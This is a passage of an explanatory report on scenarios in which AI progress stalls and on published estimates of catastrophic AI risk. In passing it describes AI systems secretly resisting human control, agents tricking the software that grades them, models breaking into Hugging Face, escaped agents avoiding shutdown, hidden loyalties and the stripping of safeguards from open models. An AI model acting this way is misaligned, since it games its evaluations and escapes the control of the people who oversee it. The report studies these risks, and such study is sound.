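In the stall scenario, larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing gains, or investment collapses, and no breakthrough restores progress. AI in 2030 resembles AI in 2025. It has broad knowledge but still makes things up, and people have to write detailed instructions and check the results. Hobbs and colleagues compare this plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. If progress only slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks. If progress continues, AI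 does month-long professional projects under general direction, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work.

The OECD paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and AI has already passed the 4-hour ceiling of its first path. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November. That also exceeds the two days of the second path if a day means 8 working hours, but not if it means 24 hours. Progress could still stall, but it would now do so at a higher level than the paper describes.

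The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives the British government five scenarios for testing its policies. Progress slows after 2028 in two of them. In "Slow Burn", the causes are limited computing power, weaknesses in current designs and a shortage of specialised data. In "Open Frontier", conflict disrupts the supply of chips. AI has almost the same abilities in both. It writes nearly all code and beats experts where answers are easy to check, but it is poor at open-ended work and original insight.

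The other three scenarios assume faster progress. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most remote work, but people mostly keep their jobs. In "Transformation Economy", AI can also do most remote work, and large numbers of people lose their jobs. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly resists human control.

Even the least capable AI in these scenarios is well above the level of early 2026, so "Slow Burn" is a slowdown rather than a complete stall. In that scenario, AI supports discoveries but can't make breakthroughs on its own. AI has already passed this limit in mathematics, where it has solved famous open problems.

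Progress stalls for different reasons in "Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. In this scenario, companies run out of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. A trade war and disappointing products then scare off investors. By late 2026, progress has nearly stopped, and developers turn to small, cheap models that run on phones.

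That date was wrong. AI improved faster in 2026 than before, and the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported in November. The causes CFG describes could still take effect later.

### A technical limit

Progress would hit a technical limit if extra computing power, data and research stopped producing better AI. Bengio and colleagues note that the scaling laws have held while models grew about a millionfold, but they are not guaranteed to continue holding. A model can also make the technical gains the laws predict and still disappoint, as with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew.

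Data could run short too. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train models on nearly that much. Images and video could supply far more, although a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. AI can also produce its own training data in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check the answers. Without such checks, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

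A technical limit would probably appear first in work that is hard to check. METR's results show no sign of a general limit, since time horizons have been doubling faster than before. But METR measured the latest ones on tasks with checkable answers, where a limit would probably appear last.

### A shortage of chips, power, money or consent

Bengio and colleagues report forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow 125-fold by 2030. They calculate that it would grow about 3,000-fold if the recent fivefold annual growth continued. Over the same five years, 125-fold growth works out to only about 2.6-fold a year, so the forecast is compatible with a considerable slowdown.

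The evidence on each input is mixed:

- *Chips and memory.* A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. AI companies have so far coped by outbidding other buyers. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, Android Authority reported in December.
- *Energy.* The largest training runs in 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think the United States is probably building enough to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which would not cover the top of that range.
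- *Capital.* A leading training run cost about $500 million in computing alone in early 2026, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Investors will pay for this only as long as they expect a return.
- *Local consent.* In November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, Political Wire reported. Companies can build elsewhere, but each refusal costs them time.

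Capital looks the most vulnerable, because it could disappear within months. Both British slowdown scenarios include a market crash in 2028.

A shortage of computing power would slow progress more than stop it. Suppose computing power grows fivefold each year and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year, for a combined 15-fold gain. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same gain would take about two and a half years instead of one. It might take longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

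### A deliberate slowdown

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down, as advocates of pacing want. So far they have done little beyond Anthropic's training delay and its pause in releases, and the proposed legal limits have not been enacted.

In a deliberate slowdown, developers would know how to make AI more capable but would hold back. They could restrict the most dangerous abilities first, which a shortage of chips would not let them do. But the slowdown would last only as long as everyone who could break it chose not to.

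### If abilities froze in December 2026

Suppose no AI ever becomes more capable than the best systems of December 2026, including unreleased ones. People still keep copying these systems, building products around them and giving them more work. Progress is unlikely to stop so neatly, but the assumption helps separate the dangers of existing AI from those of future AI.

**AI takeover.** Yudkowsky and Soares' prediction is about superintelligence, so it would no longer apply. A takeover by existing systems also looks very unlikely, because they complete a day's work only half the time and defeating humanity would be far harder. If a plan needed ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, it would work about once in a thousand attempts. Agents can retry and help one another, so the true odds could be higher, and outsiders know little about the strongest internal models.

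Smaller losses of control would continue, because the models that broke into Hugging Face would be no safer. Those models could also become more dangerous without becoming more capable if people put them in charge of power grids or weapons, which in Carlsmith's terms would raise an AI's chance of success. Safety researchers could, however, study the same models for years instead of months. They would need funding to do so, and in both British slowdown scenarios, cuts in investment hold back safety research.

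**Mass harm by small groups.** Cyberattacks would remain a serious threat, especially at first. The threat should shrink over time, except to organisations that never install updates, because an AI of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, and the program's makers can use the same AI to find and fix them.

The biological risk is harder to judge. Beginners got little measurable help from AI in the laboratory in 2025, but the models of late 2026 are better, and people would learn to use them more skilfully even if the models stopped improving. A freeze would at least rule out the far more capable AI that Amodei thinks could bring mirror life much closer.

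**Seizure of power.** A freeze would make it hard for anyone to keep a large lead in AI, because rivals could catch up. A company could no longer count on having vastly superior AI to design a secret army or hack everyone else's robots. AI systems could still have secret loyalties, but probably only in the crude forms that researchers have produced so far.

If AI progress stalled, leaders could still use AI to increase their power, even without a technical lead over rivals. Existing AI can help sort through messages, find critics and write propaganda, and a government could use it to replace officials who might refuse an order. Whoever owned the most chips could also run the most copies of an AI model. The main danger would therefore be the gradual removal of checks on a leader. Robot armies would be a more distant danger.

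**Gradual disempowerment.** Much of this process would continue, because it depends on how widely people use AI, and firms have barely begun to reorganise around what AI can already do. CFG argues that wider use of current AI would be enough to cause large social changes. Bales' polycrisis scenario assumes rapid improvement, but existing AI could still cause several of the harms he describes.

Lost jobs would be less likely to lead to lost influence if progress stalled. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3%, so AI still fell short of a professional on most of the projects. If employers and governments still needed people for a large share of their work, people would keep some ability to strike, bargain and vote for changes. Clerks and translators could still lose out badly while the population as a whole kept its leverage.

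If AI abilities stop improving, an intelligence explosion is impossible by definition. Existing AI could still speed up mathematics, software and some laboratory science for years. But a century of progress in a decade would be much less likely, and governments would have more time to deal with each new technology.

| Threat | What remains | What weakens | What disappears | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
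| AI takeover | Escapes and other limited losses of control | Takeover by existing AI | Takeover by superintelligence | Government Office for Science on limited losses of control; the rest is analysis |
| Mass harm by small groups | Cyberattacks and some help with biology | Attacks on well-maintained software | Weapons that only far more capable AI could design | Government Office for Science on cyberattacks and biology; the rest is analysis |
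| Seizure of power | Surveillance, propaganda and the gradual removal of checks | Secret loyalties and robot armies | Coups that need a vast lead in AI | Analysis |
| Gradual disempowerment | Job losses and dependence on AI | The loss of workers' leverage | The replacement of people in nearly all work | Government Office for Science on jobs and dependence; the rest is analysis |
| Runaway speed | Faster research where AI is already good | A century of progress in a decade | An intelligence explosion | Analysis |

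A freeze would therefore remove most routes to extinction but leave many routes to serious harm. We can expect less danger if progress stalls, but precautions against cyberattacks and the abuse of surveillance would still be needed.

### Cheaper copies and open models

Existing abilities would also get cheaper. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $63 million in two years and $8 million in four. Many more companies, and eventually some criminal groups, could afford to train a model as capable as today's best. The price would fall more slowly if progress stalled for lack of new ideas, since new ideas also make training cheaper.

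Most people would not need to train a model, because anyone can download an *open-weight* model, and users can remove its safeguards. The Government Office for Science estimates that an open model currently matches the best closed one after about three months. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month lag means that open models can handle tasks only about 56% as long as those the best closed models can handle. In a freeze, open models would catch up unless developers stopped releasing them. Companies' classifiers would then offer much less protection, because attackers could use an equally good model without them.

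Two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have about equally capable AI, but they score 4 and 2 out of 5 for security. In "Open Frontier", capable open models are widespread, attackers usually stay ahead of defenders, and agents that have escaped control gather resources and avoid being shut down. The scores were chosen to make the scenarios differ, so they are not evidence of what would happen. But they show why a forecast of AI's abilities is not enough to predict the harm.

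Open models would also reduce some risks. Outside researchers could examine them freely, and a would-be dictator would find it harder to keep powerful AI from everyone else.

A stall could even speed up adoption. A firm that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to wait before rebuilding its business around the current one. If the models stopped changing, firms could train staff, write procedures and settle legal questions without starting again every year. But they might instead lose interest, as many do in "Slow Burn", where public opposition and unreliability limit the use of AI.

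### How a stall could end

People might mistake a long plateau for the end of AI progress. The Government Office for Science warns that slow progress could make a sudden breakthrough more likely to surprise institutions later. This could happen if, as its "Slow Burn" scenario suggests, developers look for new designs that depend less on scale and eventually find one.

The danger of a sudden restart depends on what caused the stall. A shortage of chips or electricity would probably ease gradually, as new factories and power stations opened. A single new idea could overcome a technical limit, and it might also make precautions built for today's models obsolete. Companies could apply the idea immediately in any data centres they had built in the meantime. The most powerful groups of AI chips have doubled in performance about every ten months since 2020. If that rate continued through a 30-month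 plateau, developers would have eight times the computing power by the end. If investors had pulled out, there would be much less spare capacity. A deliberate slowdown could end as soon as one government or company abandoned it.

In one of the two endings of "Plateau", a last enormous training run succeeds, and policymakers treat it as an isolated case. Four months later, a rival releases an open model of similar ability, with safeguards meant to be permanent. By December 2027, outsiders have removed the safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks hits small businesses and local governments. A government that had disbanded its testing teams during the years of slow progress would have only those few months to rebuild them.

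## How likely these outcomes are said to be

Whether a government should keep its testing teams through a long plateau depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. People often express that likelihood as a single number, their *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports views ranging from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's opinion that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. To compare two estimates, a reader has to know the outcome, date and assumptions behind each.

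### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that, by 2070, misaligned AI systems will permanently take power from practically everyone, and that this will destroy humanity's long-term potential. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
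|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
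| This grows until practically all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first premise is the timing caveat. Someone certain that such AI would exist by 2070 would replace the 65% with 100%, which would raise the total to 7.9%. Carlsmith's doubts about timing therefore lower his estimate by less than three percentage points.

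By late 2026 the first premise looks close to true, since hacking is one of the tasks Carlsmith has in mind and OpenAI's Astra can break into many well-protected systems. The second also looks true, because companies are competing to sell AI agents. Setting both to 100% and multiplying them by the other four probabilities, unchanged, gives 9.9%. Carlsmith had already raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

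He asks readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### What can go wrong when people multiply

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people find it hard to imagine fully that they are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are careless, and that two premises each have a 90% chance of being true if the companies are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, but the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are probably linked in this way, because both become more likely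 if companies and governments respond badly to warnings.

The number of premises can also affect the estimate. People may be reluctant to give any premise more than 90%, and ten premises at 90% each multiply to only about 35%. Carlsmith repeated his estimate with only three premises and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to the longer version and tried to keep his answers consistent.

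A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, AI that fell short of Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. He therefore regards 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, including those in which people use AI to seize power.

Lifland raised a different objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. If safety required five steps, each with an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), humanity would have a 33% chance of completing them all. A consistent person would get the same answer from either question, so anyone making such an estimate should try both.

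### Why superforecasters and experts disagree

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith reports their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his figures, and the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower. Their overall estimate was 1%.

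Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Doing the same for the next two, which cover the steps from dangerous AI to human disempowerment, gives 1.3% for the superforecasters and 26% for Carlsmith. So the superforecasters thought the dangerous conditions were twice as likely to arise as he did, but that disempowerment would then be about 20 times less likely. They disagree with him mostly about whether dangerous AI would lead to disempowerment. Being certain of the first premise would raise their 1% estimate only to about 1.25% if nothing else changed.

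Their answers also show the problem with multiplying, since the product of all six medians is only 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The period matters too. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting risks to humanity and trying to persuade one another, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The tournament found large disagreements between the two groups. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the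 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon severe harm would come and how bad it would be.

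Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with results on four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%. This is a good reason to discount low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress, but a weaker reason to reject the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith, because they already thought the necessary technology was more likely than he did.

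The result also does not show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it, which may distort his judgement. A tournament participant replied to his post that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. If that one person's impression is right, the superforecasters' low numbers deserve less weight.

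### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which was conducted in 2023 and covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One version of the question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date or condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 responses to this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

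The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which the median alone does not show.

Before a 2026 public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question. These people had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so the difference between 5% and 50% is poor evidence that opinion in general has shifted.

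AI researchers may not be the best judges of this risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Some low estimates may therefore come from people who have never considered the main arguments. But people who know those arguments well often studied them because they were already worried.

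According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

### Estimates that depend on the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people) within five years. Grey and Segerie would class this as catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

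Forecasters answered once for slow progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant, and once for rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These risks are conditional on the pace of progress. Ignoring intermediate cases, a 30% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk by 2100 of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%, and a 60% chance gives 6.8%.

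Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress therefore have some reason to raise their risk estimates, even if they mainly doubt the mechanism.

The 10% figure doesn't separate takeover from misuse, but the forecasters' other answers give some idea of what they expect. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure, then from military systems, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Superforecasters take harm from AI seriously, but their answers to Carlsmith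 suggest that they mainly doubt it would grow into the loss of human control.

If progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel also sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. This figure includes backsliding for any reason, so it is not an estimate of AI-enabled coups.

### What insiders have said

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

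Amodei has given higher numbers for a much broader outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an interview in which he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. His estimate included both failures of AI models and misuse by people, organisations and states. In September 2025, when asked about his p(doom), a term he said he hated, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

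News reports often lose these distinctions. In June 2025 Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, then gave Amodei's 10–25% as his p(doom). It also reported that Musk had put the risk that AI could destroy the world as high as 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, gives a 10–20% chance of extinction, while *The Economics of p(doom)* puts his p(doom) at about 50%. Hinton may have been answering different questions, but readers can't tell from the numbers alone.

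| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity | By 2070 | None | Above 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | None | Median 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | By 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| Musk, reported in 2025 | AI destroys the world | None reported | None reported | Up to 20% |
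| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None stated | Above 10% |

One person could believe both Amodei's and Hubinger's figures, but Hubinger and the expert panel disagree. If AI killed everyone within ten years, that would also count as the outcome the panel considered, a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050. Hubinger must therefore give that outcome a chance of more than 10%, whereas the median expert gave it 5%, even with rapid progress.

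### Amodei's objection to a fixed chance

All these figures are open to Amodei's objection that building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on people's choices. He adds that well-built AI could help defend people against AI that others build carelessly.

Amodei is right that none of these estimates describes a fixed property of AI, because each is partly a forecast of what people will do. Suppose the risk is 2% if companies are careful and 20% if they are careless, and both are equally likely. The overall risk is 11%, but a law that made careful behaviour 90% likely would reduce it to 3.8%. People can still estimate probabilities, as Amodei does, but they should state what they assume about laws and safeguards.

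People may also become more careful as the danger grows. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally to prevent a catastrophe. Some members of the expert panel similarly expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of people. This would work only if the warnings came early enough and people acted on them.

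Several companies make these choices. Coxon said researchers at the leading companies can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.6%. If one of them eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only to about 7.8%.
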